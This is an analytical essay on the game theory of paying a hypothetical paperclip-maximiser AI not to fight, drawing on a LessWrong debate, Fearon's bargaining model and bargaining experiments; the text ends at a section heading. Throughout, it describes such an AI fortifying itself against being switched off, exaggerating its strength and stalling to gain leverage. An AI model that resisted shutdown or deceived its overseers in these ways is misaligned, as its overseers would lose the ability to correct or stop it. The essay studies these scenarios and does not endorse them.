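# Paying a paperclip maximiser to stand down: when offers of peace reward arming

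## The paperclip maximiser case and the objection to paying

Economists and political scientists have long used game theory to study bargaining under the threat of conflict. Two parties want the same land, money or materials, and can either divide them by agreement or fight over them. Fighting uses up part of what they both want, so there is usually some division that would leave each of them better off than a fight. But each party's share depends on how well it would have done in the fight, so a party that fully expects to settle may still gain from weapons it never uses.

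The difficulty is clearest when one party, the payer, offers the other, the recipient, a concession for keeping the peace. If the payer offers more when it would lose more in a fight, the recipient gains by increasing what the payer would lose. The payer makes the offer to avoid the waste of fighting, but the offer gives the recipient a reason to waste resources on arms.

The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from the literature on artificial intelligence, simplifies this problem. It is an imagined, highly capable agent that values only the number of paperclips. According to the reference entry *Paperclip Maximizer*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first described it in 2003, and paperclips make a good example because hardly anyone would build such a machine and hardly anyone cares about paperclips as people do about curing cancer or winning wars.

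A paperclip maximiser has no stake in human welfare and humans have none in its paperclips, so neither side will concede anything out of sympathy. The agent feels no gratitude for a concession and holds no grudge over a refusal. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, specified that it feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips and no sense of betrayal if humans cheat it. When a peace offer between governments fails, one can always suspect pride, fear or domestic politics, but when an offer to a paperclip maximiser fails, only the incentives can explain it.

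Two sides with no values in common may still be able to bargain. In Yudkowsky's story, four billion people have a fatal disease, and the cure needs a substance that the paperclip maximiser wants for paperclips. Each side can cooperate or seize some of the substance for itself, and seizing destroys part of it. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the maximiser gains two paperclips. If both seize, one billion people live and it gains one. Both therefore prefer mutual cooperation to mutual seizure, but each would do even better by seizing while the other cooperates. If only the humans seize, three billion people live and the maximiser gains nothing. If only the maximiser seizes, it gains three paperclips and none of the four billion live. Giving up a billion lives so that the maximiser can have two paperclips is grotesque, and Yudkowsky chose the numbers to make readers indignant.

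### The LessWrong exchange

In June 2017 several people on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued about paying such an agent in the comments under a post about self-modifying AI systems. They began with a more general disagreement about war between agents. One participant held that sufficiently advanced agents will nearly always go to war because neither can prove its goals to the other, since any source code an agent hands over as evidence may be fake. Another answered that war wastes resources, and that agents who agree on how a war would go can skip it and divide the resources in the proportion the war would have produced. A third cited the political scientist James Fearon, who had traced wars between rational states to two main causes. Either the states hold private information that they have reason to hide, or one of them cannot trust the other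 to keep a deal.

A sceptic asked why anyone should share resources with a paperclip maximiser they could turn off, and compared sharing to Britain's appeasement of Hitler.

The advocate of sharing replied that the agent should be switched off if this can be done without loss, but that if a war would destroy an amount X, it is better to merge with the agent and spend X/2 on paperclips. This splits equally what the two sides save by not fighting. In this proposal, the two agents merge by bargaining over the design of a new one, building it where both can watch, gradually handing it all their resources and then shutting themselves down. The new agent pursues a weighted sum of both sets of goals, with the weights set by the bargaining.

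The sceptic's central objection is that offering to share gives the paperclip maximiser a reason to arm itself. Suppose switching it off costs Y, and the payer shares whenever Y is higher than X/2. The paperclip maximiser then has a reason to invest in defences or weapons until Y reaches that level. This starts an arms race that lasts until negotiation becomes more profitable, and the arms race can turn into a war before then.

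This version of the objection somewhat understates the problem. The sceptic treats the payment as a fixed sum that the agent receives once attacking it would cost enough, so arming beyond that threshold would gain it nothing. But X and Y are hard to separate, because the war that would destroy X is the attempt to switch the agent off. If the payment is half of what that attempt would cost, each added unit of cost raises the payment by half a unit, and the agent has a reason to keep arming until further arms would cost it more than they add to the payment.

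The advocate denied that the paperclip maximiser needs to build anything. Both agents can foresee the arms race, the war that might follow, and what each of them would lose, and they can include those forecasts in the terms of the merger from the start. If the paperclip maximiser had a button that could destroy half of everything the payer values, the merged agent would give paperclips more weight. The button is an odd example, because an agent that has one has already armed. The advocate needs the stronger claim that a button the agent could build, but has not built, should also give paperclips more weight.

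The sceptic did not expect the talks to go so smoothly, because each agent might try to look stronger than it was. Business experience had taught the sceptic to expect some cheating in almost every deal, and a new kind each time. Commenters in the thread also worried that a weaker side might drag out the negotiations if time helped it gain power, or might fake the size of its army. One alleged that North Korea had done this with wooden missiles at a military show.

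The advocate conceded that bargaining between AIs is very hard, that almost nobody understands it, and that deception will probably play a part in it. One proposed remedy for hidden strength was that when one agent claims a secret advantage, the other commits in advance to paying more if an agreed check confirms the claim. Critics objected that announcing a secret's existence already gives something away. They added that the payer might have to open its own source code to make its commitment visible, which would expose its own secrets, and that the secret advantage might be a way of escaping commitments.

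In their book chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger take a position close to the sceptic's. They argue that a self-improving AI will tend to militarise, either to fight its rivals or to increase its bargaining power, and that an arms race may improve each AI's bargaining position even if none of them plans a war. In their example, this happens even between two benevolent AIs. One suspects the other of lying about its goals, and source code cannot resolve the suspicion because it could be fake, so both keep a truce while they prepare to fight. They also give a historical reason to doubt that foresight is enough to prevent an arms race. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, warned in 1945 of the arsenals to come, but the nuclear arms race went ahead. This precedent has limited force against the LessWrong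 advocate, since the United States and the Soviet Union could not merge or bind themselves in any comparable way.

### What each side would get

In an invented example, a payer and a recipient want the same resources, which are worth 100 units to each. The payer would certainly succeed if it tried to switch the recipient off, but the fight would destroy 20 units.

The *disagreement point* is what each side would get if they made no deal. Here that is 80 units for the payer and nothing for the recipient.

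The *surplus* is what the two sides together save by settling instead of fighting, here 20 units. A surplus makes a fight puzzling, because both sides could gain by sharing it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, call a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that all the agents involved would prefer. A fight between these two is costly in this sense, since settling leaves the payer with 90 units and the recipient with 10, while fighting leaves them with 80 and nothing. The LessWrong advocate assumed that sufficiently rational agents would reach an outcome they all prefer. Clifton and colleagues examine the opposite claim, that highly capable AI systems might still fail to avoid conflicts that are costly by their own standards.

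The *price of peace* is the share or payment the recipient gets in a settlement. Any price between 0 and 20 units leaves neither side worse off than a fight would, and the X/2 rule sets the price at 10.

*Arming* is any costly investment in weapons or defences that changes what either side would get from a fight. Suppose the recipient spends 5 units on fortifications, so that a fight would destroy 40 units instead of 20. Under the X/2 rule it collects 20 instead of 10, which leaves it with 15 after the cost of the fortifications. The payer is left with 80 instead of 90, so the two sides together lose 5 units even though they never fight.

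A *binding agreement* is one that neither side can break after taking its benefits. The LessWrong merger is meant to be binding because once both original agents have shut down, neither is left to cheat. The sceptic objected that the shutdown is a weak point, because one agent could break its word while the other complies. The advocate answered that an AI could devise a very secure way of merging, so people would not have to. The players in Yudkowsky's story have no such mechanism. They meet once, humans can neither make nor destroy paperclips in the agent's universe, and each side does better by seizing the substance whatever the other does. Classical game theory predicts that they will lose the surplus, even though both can see it.

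Paying a paperclip maximiser to stand down is less one-sided than the ransom that the word "payment" suggests, in which one side threatens and the other buys it off. The payer would start the fight by trying to switch off the recipient, which faces extinction and threatens only to make the attempt damaging for the payer. A wall around the recipient's power supply would protect it and also increase the payment it could demand, but the recipient would have a reason to build the wall even if nobody had offered it anything. In a LessWrong comment that reverses the roles, a benevolent AI suspects that its neighbour is a paperclip maximiser and openly uses resources to guard its power source, so that the neighbour will decide an attack isn't worthwhile.

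The comparison with Hitler does not quite fit, for the same reason. Britain made concessions to a government that was threatening its neighbours, whereas the paperclip maximiser in the sceptic's question has so far threatened no one. An agent that wants all matter for paperclips would presumably threaten others eventually.

### Four ways to raise the price

The people arguing on LessWrong tended to conflate several ways a recipient might seek better terms. At least four are worth distinguishing, because a remedy for one may not address another.

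A recipient can make a fight more destructive even if it has no chance of winning. The fortifications in the example do this, and so would the button. Doomsday weapons are the extreme case, because they would destroy everyone, including their owner. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that if several AIs built such weapons with incompatible conditions for setting them off, catastrophe would be inevitable, as in a game of chicken where both drivers have thrown away their steering wheels. How much the payment rises with the damage depends on how the two sides divide the surplus, and the LessWrong advocate gave no argument for dividing it equally rather than giving the recipient a tenth or nearly all of it.

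The recipient can also make its own victory more likely. Suppose a fight still destroys 20 units, but the recipient has built an army that gives it a one in four chance of winning and keeping the other 80. It can now expect 20 units from fighting, and the payer can expect 60. The surplus from peace is still 20, so if they split it equally, the recipient gets 30 units. That is three times what it got before, though a fight would do no more damage. A payer that followed the X/2 rule would consider only the damage and offer 10, and the recipient would prefer to fight. The payer can build up its own forces in response. Both might then end up on the old terms with less to divide, or one might come out ahead. If the recipient's army is what keeps the payer from attacking at all, the resources used to build it may not all be wasted.

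Exaggerating strength takes fewer resources than building it, and it earns the same payment if the payer believes the claim. Under the X/2 rule, a recipient that could destroy 20 units but persuades the payer it could destroy 40 collects 20 units without building anything. A payer who knows this may also disbelieve true claims, and the two may then fight even though both would rather settle. The LessWrong participants never agreed on whether an honest recipient could prove its strength without revealing the secret that makes it strong.

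Finally, a recipient can stall while it grows stronger. If it expects to have the army from the example within a year, a settlement now brings it 10 units and a settlement next year brings 30, less the cost of the army, so it will prolong the negotiations. A payer that foresees this may prefer to attack while the recipient is still weak. The LessWrong advocate's answer amounts to paying something near next year's price today because of an army that does not yet exist. This is a strange thing to ask of a payer, though it would perhaps leave the payer better off than the alternatives. It is also unclear what would stop the recipient from using the money to build the army and then demanding more.

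If the payer will refuse all demands for a higher price, and the recipient knows this, the recipient has no reason to arm, or do anything else, to raise its price. It would still want defences against the off switch, and the payer would still have to accept the losses of a fight or leave the recipient alone. How much arming a policy of refusal would prevent therefore depends on whether the recipient is arming in the hope of payment or for fear of shutdown.

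## How the cost of fighting sets the price of peace

The LessWrong advocate offered X/2 as the price of peace without deriving it. A standard political science model of war gives this figure if the payer is certain to win and the two sides split equally what they save by not fighting. The model also gives a price when the payer might lose, and can be used to work out how much a recipient gains from different kinds of weapons.

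### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, modelled war as a costly lottery. A payer and a recipient dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, the payer wins the whole prize with probability p and the recipient with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs the payer c1 and the recipient c2, whoever wins. The payer can therefore expect p − c1 from a fight and the recipient can expect (1 − p) − c2, and these two amounts are the disagreement point.

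The recipient gains from any settlement that gives it more than (1 − p) − c2. The payer gains from any settlement that leaves it more than p − c1, so it will concede at most 1 − (p − c1), or (1 − p) + c1. The *bargaining range* is the set of divisions between these limits, all of which both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is c1 + c2, the total cost of the fight, which is also the surplus. Such divisions therefore exist whenever fighting has a cost.

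Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Scholars had often thought war was sufficiently explained if each side expected the benefits to outweigh the costs, as both people do here. Fearon objects that a profitable fight is still a bad choice when a settlement would be more profitable for both.

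The costs c1 and c2 are measured relative to the value of the prize, so a side that cares little about the prize has a high cost even if the fight would do it little damage. A payer with a lot to lose elsewhere may therefore prefer to hand over the whole prize, no matter how likely it is to win.

The result assumes that there is one true probability that the payer would win, and that both sides know that one exists, even if their estimates of it differ. If both are too optimistic, they may see no range. The result also assumes that neither side likes gambling, so each must like half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks most leaders meet this condition, with Hitler as a possible exception. A paperclip maximiser that maximises the expected number of paperclips just meets it, because it is indifferent between the two.

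The prize must also be divisible. Fearon points out that when a prize is hard to share, as a throne is, states can usually compensate with money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France, and threats of force in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war that year. Energy and metal, which a paperclip maximiser would want, are much easier to divide than a throne.

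### Splitting the surplus

The bargaining range leaves open which settlement the two sides will choose. That depends on the *division rule*, the rule or norm by which they fix a settlement once they know the disagreement point. If they split the surplus equally, the recipient gets what it could expect from a fight plus half of c1 + c2:

price of peace = (1 − p) − c2 + (c1 + c2)/2 = (1 − p) + (c1 − c2)/2

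The usual argument for this rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. His bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. When each side values the resource in proportion to how much of it it gets, the gains add up to a fixed surplus, and their product is largest when they are equal. (A rectangle with a fixed perimeter has the largest area when it is a square, for the same reason.)

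The X/2 figure in the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem* is now easy to derive. The payer is certain to win, so p = 1, and it would lose X in the fight, so c1 = X. The recipient would end the fight switched off with a payoff of zero, which fighting cannot lower further, so c2 = 0. The price is 0 + (X − 0)/2, or X/2.

The paperclip maximiser gets a higher price for peace because c2 is set to zero, which means it has nothing to lose outside the disputed territory. If it already had a factory elsewhere and would lose that too in a fight, c2 would be positive, and each unit of this loss would lower the price by half a unit.

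The formula also gives the price of 30 units in the earlier example, where the recipient's army had a one in four chance of winning. The winner bears the 20 units of destruction, so the expected cost is 15 for the payer and 5 for the recipient, and the price is 25 + (15 − 5)/2 = 30.

Other division rules give very different prices. If the payer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it needs to offer only slightly more than (1 − p) − c2. If the recipient can make such an offer, it can demand almost (1 − p) + c1. In the LessWrong case, these prices are close to zero and close to X. The equal split is halfway between them, but the cost of the war does not make that the right settlement.

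### What each kind of weapon is worth

Under an equal split, each extra unit of damage that fighting would do to the payer raises the price of peace by half a unit. The price is midway between the most the payer would pay, which rises by a full unit because the payer has more to lose, and the least the recipient would accept, which stays the same.

Improving the recipient's chance of winning raises the price of peace twice as much as an equally valuable change in one side's cost of fighting. Suppose the prize is 100 units and the recipient's chance of winning rises by one percentage point, while the costs of fighting stay the same. The recipient can now expect one more unit from a fight, and the payer one less. The least the recipient will accept and the most the payer will offer both rise by one unit, so the price does too.

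How much the reward for being able to do damage differs from the reward for being able to win depends on the division rule. If the recipient makes the final offer, it can demand nearly everything up to the payer's limit, so each unit of damage it could do is also worth a full unit and the difference disappears. If the payer makes the final offer, the recipient gets only what it could expect from fighting. Extra damage to the payer then brings it nothing, while an army still brings it a full unit for each percentage point added to its chance of winning. A payer that can hold to a final offer can therefore remove the reward for purely destructive weapons, but not for weapons that help the recipient win.

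These values change somewhat when the fight destroys part of the prize, as in the army example, because each side then bears the destruction in proportion to its chance of winning. Under an equal split, each extra unit of destruction raises the price by p − ½, where p is the payer's chance of winning. That is half a unit if the payer is certain to win, a quarter if its chance is 75 per cent, and nothing if the sides are evenly matched. A recipient more likely to win than lose would lower its own price by making the fight more destructive, so weapons that ruin the prize are worth most to a side that expects to lose. An army is worth a little less than before because there is less left to win. With 20 of the 100 units destroyed, each percentage point it adds to the recipient's chance of winning raises the price by 0.8 of a unit.

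### A recipient that arms alone

The recipient must weigh the price it expects to receive against the cost of building weapons. Suppose the prize is 100 units, the payer is certain to win, and the payer builds nothing in response. The recipient can build weapons that would do D units of damage to the payer in a fight, at a cost of D²/80. The first units of capacity cost little, and each further unit costs more than the last. The recipient bears this cost before the bargaining starts and can't recover it, so the payer has no reason to compensate it for that cost.

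With an equal split, the price of peace is D/2 and the recipient's net gain is D/2 − D²/80.

| Damage capacity (D) | Cost of building it | Price of peace | Recipient's net gain | Payer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 5 | 3.75 | 95 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 90 |
| 30 | 11.25 | 15 | 3.75 | 85 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The recipient does best at D = 20. Each unit of capacity raises the price by 0.5. The twentieth unit costs about 0.49 to build and the twenty-first about 0.51, so the recipient builds the twentieth and stops. In general, it arms until the cost of one more unit equals the amount that unit adds to the price. Here, D/40 = ½, so D = 20.

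Once the weapons exist, paying is sensible, because the payer keeps 90 units by settling and would keep only 80 by fighting. Against an unarmed opponent, it would have kept all 100. The payer gives up 10 units, but the recipient gains only 5 because it spent 5 on weapons that nobody uses. It built them because it expected the payer to make the sensible choice and settle.

The LessWrong sceptic expected negotiation to end the arms race. In this example the two sides can negotiate from the start, but the recipient keeps arming until the rising cost of weapons stops it. If weapons are cheaper, the recipient arms more. If the same capacity cost half as much (D²/160), the recipient would build 40 units, collect 20 and net 10, and the payer would keep 80. Halving the cost of weapons doubles the payment, and the recipient still spends half of it on arms.

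The division rule has an even stronger effect. If the recipient gets a quarter of the surplus instead of half, it builds 10 units of capacity and collects 2.5. Halving its share cuts the payment to a quarter of what it was, because the recipient also builds less, which shrinks the surplus. If it could take the whole surplus, it would build 40 units and collect 40, leaving the payer with 60. A payer that insists on giving a smaller share therefore saves more than the change in share alone would save, provided the recipient knows the split before it decides how much to build.

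### Experiments on real bargaining

All of this assumes that settlements move with the disagreement point at the predicted rate. Experimenters can test that directly, because they can set what each person gets if talks fail.

Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, had pairs of online participants in the United States divide 100 tokens. Each pair had 60 seconds to exchange proposals and could not communicate in any other way. If neither player accepted a proposal in time, each received a fixed amount that both knew in advance, between 30 and 60 tokens. Participants played 11 rounds, with the fixed amounts varying between rounds and partners reshuffled each time. The experimenters ruled out a 50–50 split so that people would have to bargain instead of settling on it at once.

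If players split the surplus equally, a player's share rises by half a token for each extra token that player would get without a deal, and falls by half a token for each extra token the opponent would get. In rounds where the players could gain by agreeing, the share actually rose by 0.34 tokens and fell by 0.33. When one player would get 30 tokens without a deal and the other 60, an equal split would have given them 35 and 65. They settled on average at about 40 and 60, so the player in the weaker position took nearly all of the surplus. Heinicke and colleagues suggest that a dislike of inequality moved settlements towards an even division.

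Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found an even weaker response. Their subjects reacted to changes in their own and their opponents' disagreement payoffs only about half as much as theory predicts. This held in two bargaining games and after moderate changes in the stakes. A simple model in which people care about one another's payoffs could explain the weak response, but risk aversion could not.

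If the price of peace responded this weakly, the recipient would gain less by arming. In the one-sided example, if each unit of damage raised the price by a third of a unit instead of half, the recipient would build about 13 units of capacity instead of 20, and collect about 4.4 instead of 10. But it would be unwise to count on this with a paperclip maximiser. The most likely explanation for the weak response is that people care about fairness, and a paperclip maximiser by definition does not. The payer might, but it's hard to see why it would feel much need to be fair to a paperclip maximiser.

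Another laboratory experiment varied the chance of winning a fight. 144 University of Virginia students bargained in pairs over $10. The first player made a demand, and the second could accept it or make a counteroffer on a reduced sum of $9. The first player could then accept the counteroffer or fight. A fight cost each player $2, and the roll of a ten-sided die determined who took the $9. Both players knew the first player's chance of winning, which was 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent.

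Self-interested players who think ahead should never fight in this game. The first player's opening demand should rise from $1 at a 20 per cent chance of winning to $7 at an 80 per cent chance. The students did demand more when they were more likely to win, but the effect was weaker than predicted, and weak players asked for more than their position justified. About a quarter of the pairs fought, whether the odds were lopsided or fairly even.

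Small errors of judgement may be enough to explain both results. If an opponent sometimes rejects an offer it ought to accept, offering it the bare minimum is risky, so a careful player offers more. In a statistical model that allowed for such errors and was fitted to the data, a first player with a 20 per cent chance of winning could expect about $0.99 after its opening demand was rejected, compared with nothing under perfect play. Weak players may therefore have had some reason to ask for more than their odds seemed to warrant.

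The risk that talks will fail also makes arms a worse investment. In the one-sided example, a recipient that ends up in a fight loses everything, including what it spent on weapons. If talks failed a quarter of the time however much the recipient built, it would do best with 15 units of capacity instead of 20. The payer would then pay less when talks succeeded, but would suffer the damage when they failed.

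Heinicke and colleagues also tested a destructive weapon. In two further versions of their experiment, one player in each pair could wipe out the other's payoff if talks failed. Using the weapon left that player with 9 tokens instead of the 30 to 60 it would otherwise have received. The weapon was always available in one version, while in the other the player had to activate it first and could do so during the talks, where the opponent would see it.

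A purely self-interested player would never use this option, and an opponent who knew that would ignore it. Yet about 15 per cent of holders used it at least once. After failed talks, holders used it more often when they had little to lose and their opponent had a lot. When asked why they had used it, holders most often cited retaliation, curiosity and anger.

Holders of the weapon got better terms when they reached an agreement, and in the version with activation, opponents raised their offers by about 8 tokens after seeing the option activated. Yet holders did not earn significantly more overall than players without the option, while their opponents lost about 2.5 tokens a round when the option was always available. Some holders lost their gains by using the weapon. Others pushed their opponents into agreements that left the pair with less than they would have had by walking away. Holders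 gained most clearly when they would have received 30 tokens without a deal and their opponents 60. In the version with activation, holders in that position earned about 7 tokens more than players without the option, and their opponents earned about 10 fewer.

The button in the LessWrong exchange resembles this option. Pressing it after losing a fight would produce no paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't value revenge. The payer could reasonably ignore the threat unless the maximiser had committed in advance to pressing the button or could still save itself by pressing it. Fortifications avoid this problem because they damage the payer as it attacks, without any further decision by the recipient. If the two options required the same resources and would do equal damage, the recipient should build the fortifications.

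## Arming by both sides before a settlement

In the one-sided example, the payer built nothing while the recipient armed. A payer that can also arm will usually do so, because its weapons lower the recipient's chance of winning and so reduce what the payer must offer for peace. How much the two sides arm depends on how arms affect the chance of winning and on the terms they expect if they settle.

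### Two sides fighting over a prize

A *contest success function* is a formula that turns both sides' arming into each side's chance of winning. In the version economists use most, a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms:

p1 = G1/(G1 + G2)

Here G1 and G2 are the amounts the two sides spend on arms. A side with 30 units of arms beats a side with 10 three times out of four. If neither side has arms, each has an even chance of winning.

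Suppose two sides are certain to fight over a prize R. Side 1 can expect p1 × R − G1. One more unit of arms raises its chance of winning by G2/(G1 + G2)², so it keeps arming until that increase, multiplied by R, has fallen to 1, the cost of the unit. Side 2 reasons in the same way. Both conditions hold only if the two sides spend the same amount G, which gives

R × G/(2G)² = 1, or G = R/4.

Each side spends a quarter of the prize, R, on arms, so together they use up half its value and each can expect to net R/4. If they shared the prize without arming, each would get R/2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) explain in *Economics of Conflict* that neither side will stay unarmed, because even a tiny force wins the whole prize against an unarmed opponent.

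The quarter figure depends on the formula. In a more general version, each side's arms are raised to a power m, which measures how reliably the better-armed side wins. Each side then spends m/4 of the prize, or an eighth if m is one half. Arming also falls if one side has a built-in advantage, as a defender often does. If one side's arms count for four times as much as the other's, each spends only 16 per cent of the prize, because a little more spending is less likely to change who wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions, so R/4 is a benchmark, not a forecast of military budgets.

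### Arming first and settling afterwards

In *Bargaining versus Fighting*, Skaperdas (2006) adds the possibility of a settlement. Both sides simultaneously choose how much to arm, then decide whether to fight or negotiate. They can make an enforceable deal about the prize but not about arming. As in the one-sided example, they can't recover what they spent on arms.

Suppose the prize is 100 units, a war would destroy 40 of them, and both sides arm themselves using other resources. If they expect a war, they compete for the 60 units that would survive. Each spends 15, has an even chance of winning 60, and nets 15 on average.

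Now suppose both sides expect to settle and split the surplus equally. The surplus is 40 units however much they arm, so each side gets what it could expect from a war plus 20. Another unit of arms changes a side's payoff by the same amount as it would if they were going to fight, so each side still spends 15, but it receives 50 and nets 35.

The two sides might instead divide the whole prize in proportion to their chances of winning. Once armed, both would always prefer this to fighting. But each percentage point of winning chance now brings a side one unit, compared with 0.6 of a unit in a war, so each side spends 25 on arms, receives 50 and nets 25.

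| What both sides expect | Gain from one more percentage point of winning chance | Each spends on arms | Each receives | Each nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.6 | 15 | 30 on average | 15 |
| Settlement that splits the surplus equally | 0.6 | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Settlement in proportion to winning chances | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The prospect of a settlement may or may not raise arming above its wartime level, depending on the division rule. In this example, one rule leaves arming unchanged and another raises it by two thirds, even though the weapons and the war are the same.

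Skaperdas treats these rules as one family. Each rule puts some weight on the chances of winning and the rest on dividing the prize in half, and each side's spending on arms is that weight times a quarter of the prize. The weight is 1 for dividing the prize in proportion to winning chances and 0.6, the fraction of the prize that would survive a war, for splitting the surplus. A settlement leads to more arming than a war only if the weight is higher than this fraction. Both sides would end up worse off than in a war only if the weight were above 1.4, which would give a side with a 60 per cent chance of winning more than 64 per cent of the prize. The weight can also represent uncertainty about the rule. If both sides think a mediator is as likely to halve the prize as to divide it by winning chances, the weight is 0.5 and each side spends 12.5 per cent of the prize.

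Splitting the surplus has the best support in bargaining theory, since every standard solution that treats the sides alike recommends it in this example. Under this rule, the more destructive a war would be, the less the sides arm. If a war left only 20 units, each side would spend 5 and net 45. The settlement between evenly matched sides would stay the same, but winning a war would be worth less.

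A rule that splits the prize equally, however much each side has armed, makes arms useless in negotiations but doesn't remove every reason to build them. If neither side arms, each nets 50, but either could instead build a token force, refuse to negotiate and seize the 60 units that survive the war. An unarmed equal split is safe from this only if a war would destroy at least half the prize. Otherwise, each side needs some arms to make attacking it unprofitable.

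### When arms make war more destructive

So far the assumption has been that a war destroys 40 units, however heavily armed the two sides are. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo (2017) assume instead that destruction increases with the amount of arms. They find that two evenly matched sides will then always arm more when they expect to settle than when they expect to fight, even if they split the surplus equally.

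A small change to the example shows why. Suppose that in a war each unit of arms, on either side, destroys one unit of the 100-unit prize. For a side that expects to fight, each unit of arms effectively costs 2 units, one to build it and one in expected losses from the prize, so the side spends 12.5 units on arms. If both sides expect to settle, they avoid this destruction and split the savings equally. Each side then gets back half a unit for every unit of arms it builds, which lowers the effective cost to 1.5 units and raises its spending to about 16.7.

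Both sides are still better off settling here, with about 33 units each compared with 25 from a war. Chang and Luo show that this can change if both sides make arms from the same resources they use to produce the goods in dispute. The extra arming for a settlement may then use up more than a war would destroy, and both sides would do better by fighting. However, in their model each side chooses between war and bargaining when it chooses its arms. If two sides had already armed and could still talk, they would settle, because fighting would only add the destruction. The result therefore holds only if the sides can commit to war before they arm.

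Cai (2003), in *War or Peace*, also finds more arms in peace than in war, in a model where peace has costs such as disarmament, monitoring and enforcement. Two players divide their resources between arms and production, then try to negotiate. If the cost of peace is moderate, and resources spent on arms harm the enemy more than they would yield in production, either peace or war can result, and the players always hold more arms in peace. Presumably this is because peace is worth its cost only when war would do more damage than that, which requires the players to be heavily armed.

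Cai finds a related pattern when the players arm before they know the cost of peace, in which higher levels of arms go with a higher probability of peace. But the players give up production to build those arms, and they could have had peace while giving up less if the costs of monitoring and enforcement had been lower.

### Rules that give threats less weight

If the division rule matters this much, some rules may be better for both sides than others. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) looked for a better rule in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*. In their model, two sides contest some land. Each side also has its own undisputed land, and workers who can either farm or make guns. After arming, they either fight for all the contested land or divide it by a rule they both accepted in advance.

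War destroys no land in this model, but both sides still gain from settling because land has diminishing returns, so the more land a side has, the less it benefits from additional land. Both sides would therefore prefer half the land for certain to an even chance of all or nothing.

Anbarci and colleagues compared three division rules. The split-the-surplus rule is the equal split used so far. Under the equal sacrifice rule, both sides fall short of their ideal settlements by the same amount, where a side's ideal settlement leaves its opponent with no more than a fight would. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could get.

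To see how the rules differ, suppose two sides contest 100 units of land and each side's harvest is the square root of the land it holds. All the land yields a harvest of 10, and half of it yields about 7.1. Side 1 has armed more heavily and has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so the expected harvest from a fight is 6 for side 1 and 4 for side 2.

Splitting the surplus keeps the difference of 2 between their harvests. Side 1 gets 64 units of land and harvests 8, while side 2 gets 36 and harvests 6. Under equal sacrifice, side 1's ideal is to leave side 2 with 16 units, enough for a harvest of 4, and to harvest about 9.2 from the other 84. Side 2's ideal is to leave side 1 with 36 units and harvest 8 from the other 64. Both sides give up the same amount from their ideal harvests, which differ by only about 1.2, so their actual harvests also differ by about 1.2, and side 1 gets about 58 units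 of land.

The less land a side gains by being stronger, the less it will arm. The table gives the results if a side's chance of winning is again equal to its share of the arms, and each unit of arms uses up one unit of harvest.

| Division rule | Land for a side with a 60 per cent chance of winning | Arms each side builds | Harvest left to each side after arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 64 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
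| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

Anbarci and colleagues prove that the three rules rank in this order for any two identical sides whose land has diminishing returns, under fairly mild assumptions about production and fighting. Identical sides arm equally and each get half the land under all three rules, so the rules differ only in how much they waste on arms. This is unusual in bargaining theory. If arms were already fixed, a change of rule that helped one side would hurt the other.

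Equal sacrifice produces the least arming because it uses the outcome of a fight only indirectly. When side 1's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent, side 2's expected harvest from a fight falls from 5 to 4. Splitting the surplus counts this one-unit loss in full. Under equal sacrifice, the loss matters only because side 1 could hope to leave side 2 with 16 units of land instead of 25. Those 9 extra units would add only about half a unit to side 1's harvest, since it could already hope for 75 units of land.

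This difference would disappear if each unit of land were always worth the same. In the earlier example, where a war would leave 60 of 100 units, a side with a 60 per cent chance of winning could expect 36 units from a war and its opponent 24. Splitting the surplus equally gives them 56 and 44. Their ideals are 76 and 64, so if each falls 20 units short, they again get 56 and 44. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same answer. The ranking therefore depends on diminishing returns, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't have them if the last tonne of metal makes as many paperclips as the first. If the payer values the metal in the same way, switching between these rules would not reduce arming. If only the payer has diminishing returns, the rules can give different results, but the sides are not identical, so the proof does not apply.

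Anbarci and colleagues think the result suggests a use for norms against threats. Diplomats often condemn threats while their own governments arm. Although this looks hypocritical, their statements may reduce arming on both sides if they help to maintain a habit of giving threats little weight in negotiations. Skaperdas makes a similar point about a dispute in international relations between realists, who emphasise military power, and constructivists, who emphasise norms. The balance of arms fixes only the bargaining range, so norms can still affect which settlement within it the two sides choose.

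The model includes no reason for a side to keep to the norm once it has armed. Equal sacrifice reduces arming only if a side that has armed enough to have a 60 per cent chance of winning would then accept 58 units of land instead of holding out for 64. Governments that expect to deal with each other again might accept the smaller share to protect their reputations. A paperclip maximiser has no attachment to the norm, so it would need a similar long-term interest or a binding agreement to keep to it.

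Equal sacrifice can also lose its clear advantage, but only when the two sides are very unequal. In numerical simulations, Anbarci and colleagues found some such cases in which no single rule was best for both sides. Neither of the other two rules was ever best for both.

### Trade as a reason not to arm

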